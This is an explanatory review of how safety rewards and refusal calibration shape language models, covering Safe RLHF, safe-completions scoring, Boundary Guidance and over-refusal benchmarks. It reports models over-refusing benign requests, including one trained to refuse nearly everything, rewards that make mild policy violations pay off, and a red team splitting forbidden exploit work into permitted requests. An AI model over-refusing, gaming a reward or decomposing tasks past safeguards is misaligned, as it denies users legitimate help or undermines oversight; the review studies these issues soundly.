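Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model rates highly. The reward model has learned to imitate people's preferences between answers. Safe RLHF keeps a reward model R for helpfulness and uses the cost model to set a limit on harm:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ limit

Both averages are taken over prompts and answers. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer, but replaced this with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two, which left a margin below 0 in the later rounds.

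The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds of training, researchers looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful than the original.

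The training method was Lagrangian, like many used in the simulated tasks. The update changes the logarithm of the weight on the cost, so the weight can shrink but never reach zero. Even a model well inside its limit therefore gains a little from lowering its cost further.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. In another test, they used an ordinary safety classifier to score responses for harm, and training reduced harm much less. The severity rankings therefore seem to have added useful information, despite being noisy.

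#### Very safe answers can pay for harmful ones

As the three delivery trips illustrated, good results can hide a violation when the limit applies to an average. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful.

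They also found a model whose average cost met the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, because it already met that limit.

They fix this by replacing C with max(C, 0), which they call rectification. A safe answer then counts as 0 however safe it is, so the two answers in the example average 2.5, which exceeds the limit. In training, an answer within the cutoff is rewarded only for helpfulness, while one over the cutoff is also penalized for its cost. The weight on this penalty keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as the model produces any unsafe answers.

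Peng and colleagues tested the change on two small models. They compared their Alpaca-7B model with the one Dai and colleagues had released, and they ran both methods themselves on Llama 3.2 3B.

| Starting model | Training | Answers within the cutoff | Average cost | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 6.24 | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | −12.50 | 51.2% |
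| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | 96.1% | −13.85 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Basic instruction training | 41.6% | 7.51 | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | −6.92 | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | −12.43 | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation. Its average cost of −6.92 is far below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are over the cutoff. The rectified penalty removed most of those violations. Helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, rose by 0.16 with the rectified penalty and fell by 1.20 with Safe RLHF.

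Safe answers were well inside the cutoff on average. Unsafe answers have positive costs, so the safe ones must average below −13.85 for one model and below −12.43 for the other. The one-dimensional example would lead us to expect answers just inside the cutoff, because the rectified penalty gives no credit for clearance. One possible reason for the difference is that answers don't vary smoothly from safe to harmful. A request for help with a crime may have few useful answers between a refusal far inside the cutoff and instructions far beyond it. Some safe answers could still cluster near zero, because these figures are only averages.

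Read literally, a cost of −13.85 implies less than one chance in a million that an answer is harmful, but these error rates are too high to justify that estimate. Peng and colleagues also measured these costs with the same cost model that guided training. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of the answers from both rectified models unsafe.

Other researchers have replaced the limit on average cost, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of their methods. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only its mean.

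### A safety score that stops at the line

OpenAI's safe-completions method scores each answer separately and gives it no extra credit for being safer than the policy requires. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to replace refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the prompt whether to answer fully or refuse.

The safe-completions paper opens with an example of why its researchers wanted to move away from refusal training. They gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, but o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5, trained with safe-completions, responded to the neutral version by withholding the specifications and offering general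 safety guidance.

Safe-completion training applies the safety boundary to the answer instead of the prompt. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which used to prohibit anything resembling advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier to carry out, so some general answers that were prohibited are now allowed.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which another model has read the policy and chosen between a full answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning uses the reward

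r = h × s

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Any answer that complies with the policy gets *s* = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a score in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

#### What the reward favours

Since *s* stops at 1, this is a capped margin, with the cap at the boundary between compliance and violation. If two answers both comply with the policy, a detailed one gets a higher reward than a cautious one whenever it is more helpful, even if one more sentence would have made it a violation.

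The reward can also favour crossing the line. Compare a fully compliant answer that leaves out some of what the user wanted with a complete answer that breaks the policy slightly:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, less helpful | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mild violation, fully helpful | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The violation scores higher overall because it raises helpfulness by 43% and lowers safety by only 20%. The judge would have to score its safety below 0.7 to deter it. If every violation scored 0 for safety, the compliant answer would score higher. Grading penalizes severe violations more than mild ones, as Yuan and colleagues intended, but it also allows a mild violation to be the best choice.

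The best safe alternative determines how severe a violation can be and still earn more reward. If that alternative is a bare refusal that earns 0.1, a fully helpful answer earns more with any safety score above 0.1. If the model can offer a safe alternative that earns 0.5, the violating answer needs a safety score above 0.5. Rewarding indirect help therefore reduces the range of violations that earn more than a safe response, in addition to benefiting the user.

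Errors by the judge might lead the model to keep some distance from the boundary, as noise did for the one-dimensional agent. If the judge sometimes marks down compliant answers close to the boundary, the model has an incentive to stop short of it.

#### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers to each. A judge model labelled whether each answer broke the policy and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, with dual-use covering requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

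The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which scores a flat refusal as 1 and a refusal with safety advice as 2.

Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers and 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers as safe or borderline safe. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

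The severity of the failures changed more than their number. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to 33% fewer of the safe-completion model's answers, and its policy violations tended to be less harmful, according to a judge model. Because the judge's result covers only unsafe answers, it could just mean that the model committed more mild violations. The reviewers' ratings cover all answers, so they show that the worst failures became rarer.

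The safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often in one category, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild. We would expect this pattern from the reward, because it can make a mild violation worthwhile while still penalising a severe one heavily. But a model that tries to give partial help has more opportunities to reveal too much than one that refuses, however safety is scored.

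The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compared two whole training methods. The safe-completion model learned from different examples, received rewards for helpful refusals, and had its answers graded by severity. To find out what the grading did, researchers would have to train another version in which every violation scored 0 and everything else stayed the same.

#### o3 and GPT-5

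Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They gave the lowest rating to half as many of GPT-5's answers as o3's.

The difference in severity was largest on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, where 14.7% of GPT-5's policy-breaking answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also broke the policy less often on these prompts, so extra mild violations don't explain its lower share.

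However, the two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could have contributed. The models in the controlled pair gave safe answers to the biology prompts equally often, though the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Much of the large gain in safety on those prompts may therefore come from GPT-5 being a stronger model.

#### How close the answers are to the line

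Yuan and colleagues recorded whether answers were safe and how severe the violations were, but not how far the safe answers were from a violation. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence about this distance in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models. They also reworded each dual-use prompt to see whether the answers changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

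On average, 25% of the dual-use sets produced both safe and unsafe answers, depending on the wording. The researchers scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 1 and counted unsafe answers as 0. For some models, including GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, rewording affected scores mainly because it changed whether answers were safe. GPT-5.4's scores typically varied by 0.27 across rewordings, but by only 0.08 when the researchers left out the unsafe answers. They conclude that dual-use prompts lie near this model's safety boundary.

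A model could well behave this way if its training gave no credit for keeping its distance from violations. But Google's Gemini models showed the same pattern, so OpenAI's reward isn't necessarily the cause. GPT-5.4 also had the highest average usefulness of the 20 models, again counting unsafe answers as 0.

Some of GPT-5.4's violations looked more like mistakes than deliberate choices about where to stop. The researchers took dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal instead of the unsafe detail it had originally given.

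The results also cast doubt on using a lack of detail as a measure of safety. Across all the models, 58% of high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. A general explanation can still reveal how an attack works or where a system is weak. When models instead recast the request as a safer task and answered that concretely, only 19% of the answers were unsafe.

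These figures rely on an imprecise judge. On dual-use prompts, its severity ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between one human and the others.

### Staying away from a filter's cutoff

Many developers pass a model's answers through a separate safety classifier, which replaces any answer that looks unsafe with a refusal. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that the model should avoid answers near the classifier's cutoff, because the classifier is most likely to misjudge those. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the cutoff on both sides.

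They support this with a short theorem. Let *t* be the classifier's estimate of how likely an answer is to be unsafe. The theorem assumes that the value of showing an answer never rises as *t* rises, that the value of blocking it never falls, and that the two values are equal at the cutoff. The system shows answers below the cutoff, so the value never rises as *t* increases towards it. The system blocks answers above the cutoff, so the value never falls as *t* increases further. The system therefore never does worse than at the cutoff.

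The theorem doesn't imply that the two sides are equally good. Suppose showing a harmless answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one −1, and blocking any answer 0. If the classifier's estimates are accurate, showing an answer is worth 1 − 2t on average, so the best cutoff is 0.5. The system's value falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at the cutoff, then stays at 0 all the way to t = 1. Ball and Haupt's reward for distance is

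|t − 0.5|

which gives 0.5 at both ends. In this example, a model earns as much for an obviously harmful answer that the filter blocks as for an obviously harmless one that the user sees. Their main method adds a second reward for usefulness, which comes from a general reward model and can favour the harmless answer.

#### What the distance reward added

Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and the rest were harmful questions and ordinary requests. Llama Guard 2, an open classifier, was the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what the user would have seen, and blocked answers counted as harmless but unhelpful.

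On Qwen2.5-7B, average harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness stayed about the same. The other models also became less harmful. But these comparisons are with untuned models. Ball and Haupt also trained versions on the usefulness reward alone and on the distance reward alone, and those results change how the reductions should be interpreted. The table gives helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, followed by harmfulness.

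| Model | Untuned | Usefulness reward only | Both rewards | Distance reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.38, 0.15 | 2.26, 0.17 | 1.40, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.76, 0.03 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.75, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.65, 0.11 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.67, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.79, 0.05 | 2.71, 0.03 | 2.80, 0.05 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the distance reward to the usefulness reward produced no measurable further reduction in harm. Adding it clearly helped only on Gemma. On the smallest model, it made the answers less helpful and slightly more harmful. Still, the distance reward alone did about as well as the usefulness reward on the 7B and 14B models, which shows that distance from a classifier's cutoff can be a useful training signal by itself.

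Each result comes from a single training run with answers of at most 96 tokens, or a few sentences. When Ball and Haupt retrained the 7B model on the distance reward with PPO, a different learning algorithm, harm did not change significantly. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated the models trained on distance alone as less harmful than before training, but rated all except the largest as less helpful.

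#### Refusing everything, or being openly harmful

A distance reward can make a model extremely conservative. When trained on distance alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is easy to write and the classifier rates it as clearly safe, so it gets nearly the maximum reward on any prompt. The reward doesn't measure usefulness. The larger models did not fall into refusing almost everything, perhaps because they could write answers that were both useful and clearly safe.

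In another version, Ball and Haupt used a classifier's judgment of the prompt to choose which side of the cutoff the model should aim for. If the prompt looked safe, the model got a higher reward for a safer-looking answer. If the prompt looked harmful, the model got a higher reward for an answer that looked more unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch it easily.

This raised harmfulness on three of the four models, from 0.14 to 0.27 on the 14B model, and lowered helpfulness on all four. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers, up from 33. The designers had deliberately rewarded answers far past the safety boundary and relied on the filter to block them all, but some harmful answers got through, including one that gave tips for cheating in a maths exam.

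Distance from violation is also little evidence of safety if the classifier is confidently wrong. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase the kinds of harmful answers that the classifier confidently passes. Weaker classifiers also reduced helpfulness. With ShieldGemma-2B as the classifier, the distance reward cut the 7B model's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10, though harm fell as well.

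#### Does avoiding the filter lead to the cutoff?

Ball and Haupt motivate their method by claiming that the usual alternative, training a model to avoid the filter, often pushes its answers towards the cutoff. The earlier theory supports this if an answer earns full credit once it passes the filter and a more helpful answer tends to look riskier. But if training rewards a lower value of *t* itself, the model can still earn more reward by lowering *t* further after its answer passes.

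The Boundary Guidance experiments don't test the claim, because none of the models compared was trained to get past the filter. They do show that Boundary Guidance moves answers away from the cutoff. On jailbreak prompts, 87% of the 7B model's answers were already far from the cutoff before this training, with *t* below 0.1 or above 0.9, and 97% were afterward. To test the claim, researchers would need to train the same model to get past the filter and compare the distribution of *t* before and after.

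### A capped reward for unsafe reasoning

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use a capped score for a different purpose. They want a model to think through the harmful reading of a prompt before it answers, so that it can tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning before its answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its harmfulness score. Both scores come from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

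The score for the answer can rise all the way to 1, and helpfulness earns no reward on these prompts, so the model does best by keeping its answers as far from harm as possible, which usually means refusing. Kim and Kumar made half the training prompts harmless and rewarded helpful answers to those, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

Even with the cap, the reasoning became far more harmful than it needed to be when the two scores were added into one reward for the whole response. The reasoning also became more harmful on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately prevented this.

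The final model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A model trained with the combined reward scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for the safety of its answers on harmful prompts scored 0.892. The first two models had the same cap, so it can't explain the difference between their scores.

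## Refusals by released language models

Unlike the researchers in most of those experiments, outsiders can't choose the reward for the models most people use. But they can check which requests a released model refuses and how closely those refusals match the limits in its policy. Researchers call this match refusal calibration.

### Measuring refusal calibration

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the correct refusal rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. Both rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Almost any model will give a recipe for soup, so a useful test of over-refusal needs benign prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon.

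In 2024, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a well-known set of 250 safe prompts with words or topics that people associate with harm. OR-Bench, from the same year, extends the idea with automatically generated prompts. Developers have long since replaced the models whose scores were published at the time, but researchers still run both tests on new models.

A prompt can sound dangerous without being close to violating a policy. Matched pairs of prompts, which share a topic and differ only in intent, test the boundary more directly. One prompt might ask how a tax plan would affect pensioners, and the other might ask for a post that frightens pensioners into voting against it. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built 1,539 such pairs about politics in *Safety for Whom?*.

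A tester can also sort prompts by severity and measure the refusal rate at each level. A perfectly calibrated model would go from refusing nothing to refusing everything exactly at the line. Here are three invented models:

| Prompts | Policy | Model A refuses | Model B refuses | Model C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign, close to the line | Answer | 70% | 10% | 5% |
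| Harmful, close to the line | Refuse | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse | 99% | 99% | 99% |

On clear-cut prompts, all three models look equally safe and helpful. Near the boundary, A refuses most legitimate requests and C answers most harmful ones. Adding XSTest might reveal A's problem but wouldn't reveal C's, because its 250 safe prompts measure only over-refusal.

Chang and colleagues classify every response as either a refusal or a non-refusal, so they count a safe, limited answer to a harmful prompt as an error. Other testers judge whether the answer helped anyone cause harm. Neither method measures the margin, which is how far a safe answer was from a violation.

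### Developers' figures for 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how models responded to clearly harmful and clearly benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested its models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai service puts before a user's message. The tests left out the filters that normally surround the models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model helped with, then the share of benign requests that it refused.

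| Model | Harmful, no system prompt | Harmful, claude.ai | Benign refused, no system prompt | Benign refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by a factor of 11, but with it the model refused about one benign request in 300. Both tests used the same network, so its training can't explain the difference.

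Models that refused more were not reliably safer. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many benign requests as Fable 5.1 and still helped with more harmful ones. But Anthropic did see a tradeoff in coding tests related to cyberattacks, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused benign ones more often.

Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests are better evidence of how it behaves near the boundary than its perfect score on benign ones. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make the injection safer.

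This resembles boundary-hugging, since the model withheld the forbidden item but provided closely related material. However, Anthropic deliberately graded these answers strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. A health worker might consider the advice on safer injection the right answer. Whether it counts as a violation depends on whether the policy allows advice that reduces harm to people who will take drugs anyway.

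OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on harmful requests, but a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

We also can't rank the two companies by their numbers, because they used different prompts and tested their models at different levels of reasoning effort. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens at that setting. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with reasoning switched on, the only setting it offers for that model.

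### Refusals that come from filters

Fable 5 refused only one benign request in 10,000 in Anthropic's test without a system prompt. Independent testers got very different results with the released product. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions.

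The contrast probably comes from the filters around Fable 5, which Anthropic's own test left out. When a filter flags a request, the session can switch to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no such switch. A biologist and a user with ordinary questions would therefore form opposite impressions of the product.

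Some of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. The filters let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the next version. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos is open only to approved organisations.

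EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that stricter safeguards may limit some legitimate security testing.

Filters can also hide a change in the model itself. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outside classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards always refused these requests, so testing only the complete product would not have revealed the change.

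In outside testing of Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan aimed an automated attacker at 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. We would expect more failures on dual-use questions if filter errors cluster near the boundary, but two cases are too few to establish that they do.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits. In ten cases, its testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes for a known flaw or small general-purpose tools. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying critical steps. Scoring each answer separately for safety would miss this, because each request could be well within the policy even though the whole task was not.

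### Moving the refusal boundary

Three 2026 studies tried to improve calibration on open models, where researchers can see and change what happens inside.

#### Training on both sides of the line

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer factual questions about politics. They instructed the model to refuse harmful prompts, kept the refusals that a classifier confirmed, and trained the model on them. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of prompts produced no usable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%.

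After four passes through the more complete data, the model refused 84.75% of manipulative requests, up from 9.47%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The training succeeded on harmful prompts, but the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, which makes it a real example of Model A.

This training gave every harmful prompt the same target, a refusal, regardless of severity, so it didn't reward distance from a violation. Extreme conservatism isn't evidence of a margin score, because a pass/fail target and one-sided data can produce it.

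The researchers then added about 5,000 benign prompts, each a close neighbour of a harmful one, to a version trained on the single-attempt data. For these prompts, the training penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. They measured the effect on the held-out pairs:

| Refusal rate on matched pairs | Without benign neighbours | With benign neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Benign side | 32.94% | 4.16% |
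| Harmful side | 91.88% | 87.72% |

Across the 1,539 pairs, the model refused about 443 fewer legitimate requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage those 64 answers could do, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

The source of the benign answers also affected refusals. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's answers with Qwen's own cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% but modestly increased unsafe answers. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the two datasets didn't match perfectly. The researchers also trained with a single random seed on one topic, so small differences may be noise.

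#### Two thresholds instead of one

Chang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and check its first response. Their system, RISA, gives each prompt a refusal score. Fixed rules score the obvious cases, and a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representation of the prompt scores the rest. RISA then compares the score with two thresholds, which it sets separately for each model:

- If the model refused and the score is below the lower threshold, RISA asks it to try again.
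- If the model answered and the score is above the upper threshold, RISA substitutes a refusal.
- Otherwise, it keeps the response.

If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, RISA keeps the model's first response to a prompt that scores 0.6, whether that response is right or wrong. It also keeps the first response if the prompt is too unlike the data used to calibrate the classifier. RISA is therefore designed to correct mistakes only when the score is outside the thresholds, so errors on borderline prompts are the most likely to remain.

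Split-conformal calibration sets the thresholds from the scores of held-out harmful and benign prompts. It can control the average error rate for each class, but most of the remaining errors could still fall on borderline prompts. Chang and colleagues report that safety improved on three models while general usefulness was largely preserved. They also found that unnecessary refusals are harder to correct than harmful answers, because the model has to produce a good answer on its second attempt.

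#### Attention to the wrong words

In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of over-refusal inside the network. Language models use attention heads, components that control how much each word influences the processing of later ones. In a question about how to kill a background process, the noun "process" shows that the request is harmless. Wang and colleagues found that models gave such nouns less attention in harmless prompts that sounded dangerous than in ordinary or harmful prompts.

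Strengthening attention to the nouns didn't solve the problem. The method instead compares pairs of sentences that differ only in the noun, and picks out the attention heads that respond most strongly to the harmless version. When the first word of a response suggests a refusal, the method weakens the output of those heads. A further step is meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

They compared the method with several others. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include two rivals, SCANS and Surgical, that adjust the model's internal activations more broadly:

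| Method | XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on safety examples | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| SCANS | 84% | 50% | 94% |
| Surgical | 93% | 71% | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | 92% | 87% | 92% |

The new method answered far more OR-Bench prompts, with a slightly lower safety score. On Llama-3-8B it answered 99% of XSTest prompts and 86% of OR-Bench prompts, with a safety score of 90%. The choice of test matters, since Surgical and the new method scored almost the same on XSTest but differed by 16 points on OR-Bench.

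#### Do errors cluster near the line?

These studies support a qualified yes. Over-refusals cluster on prompts that resemble harmful ones, but often only in their wording. Killing a computer process, for example, doesn't come close to violating any sensible policy, so a model asked how to do it can be far from the policy's boundary and still be close to the boundary it has learned.

The matched pairs are better evidence about the policy's line because their prompts differ in intent. López-Ávila and colleagues' model refused a third of the legitimate requests in those pairs when its training data had no benign neighbours. But their averages pool clear and borderline cases, so they don't show how quickly errors increase as requests approach the line. Uppaal and colleagues found that rewording a dual-use prompt can switch an answer between safe and unsafe, which also suggests that models are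 unreliable near the line.

### Inferring the reward from refusals

Even a precise map of a model's refusals wouldn't identify the score that produced them. Suppose a model earns 1 point for answering and nothing for refusing, and loses P points if its answer is a violation. If it estimates the probability of a violation at p, answering is worth

1 − pP

so it should refuse whenever p is above 1/P. With a pass/fail penalty of 20, it refuses above a 5% chance of a violation. If a graded penalty costs 20 points on average for the same kind of request, the model refuses at exactly the same point. A larger penalty makes it more cautious under either score.

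The two scores do differ when some violations are worse than others. If a minor violation loses 4 points and a severe one loses 100, the model should refuse when the chance of a minor violation exceeds 25% or the chance of a severe one exceeds 1%. Testers might therefore check whether the refusal rate rises with severity when the chance of a violation stays the same. But a pass/fail score could produce the same pattern if the developer added a strict filter for biology or trained on many more examples of severe misuse.

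Comparing released models doesn't rule out these alternatives, since the models also differ in size, data and policy. Published descriptions help only a little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists its tests on challenging prompts under the heading "Safe Completions", which suggests the company still uses some form of that approach, but the heading doesn't show how the current reward grades a mild violation or how much weight safety has.

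A helpful answer that comes close to violating the policy may also be what the developer wants. If the policy allows a general explanation but not instructions, a model that gives the fullest permitted explanation is behaving as intended. Such an answer is a problem if the policy draws the line in the wrong place, or if the model can't locate the line accurately enough to stop there safely.

To identify the cause of a model's refusals more easily, outsiders would need the developer to publish the formula for the safety reward, including whether the reward levels off once an answer complies and how it combines with helpfulness. They would also need the policy, the judge's error rate near its cutoff, and the mix of harmful and benign training examples. Developers should report separate refusal rates for the model alone, with its system prompt, and with its filters, and Anthropic already reports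 the first two.

These disclosures would narrow the possible explanations, but settling the question would take an experiment that the safe-completions study did not include. The developer would have to train copies of one model that differ only in whether all violations get the same score, and repeat the training with several seeds. It would then have to test the copies without filters on prompts of known severity and have people rate how close each safe answer came to a violation.

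Researchers have already run a comparison of this general kind on a small model. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions. Their five ranks run from platform policy, at 0, down to the output of tools such as web searches, at 4. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of better and worse answers and treats every violation alike. Their version requires a stronger preference for the better answer when the violation is more serious. If an instruction of rank j overrides one of rank i, the added requirement is

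0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

This is 4.8 when a tool's output overrides platform policy, but 0.3 when it overrides the user. The graded version followed the ranking more reliably than the standard one and over-refused half as often. A simpler grading based only on the gap between ranks did worse, so the result depended on how severity was graded.

The experiment's margin measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, so the results don't show whether answers moved away from a violation. A similar comparison for safety scores could test that directly.
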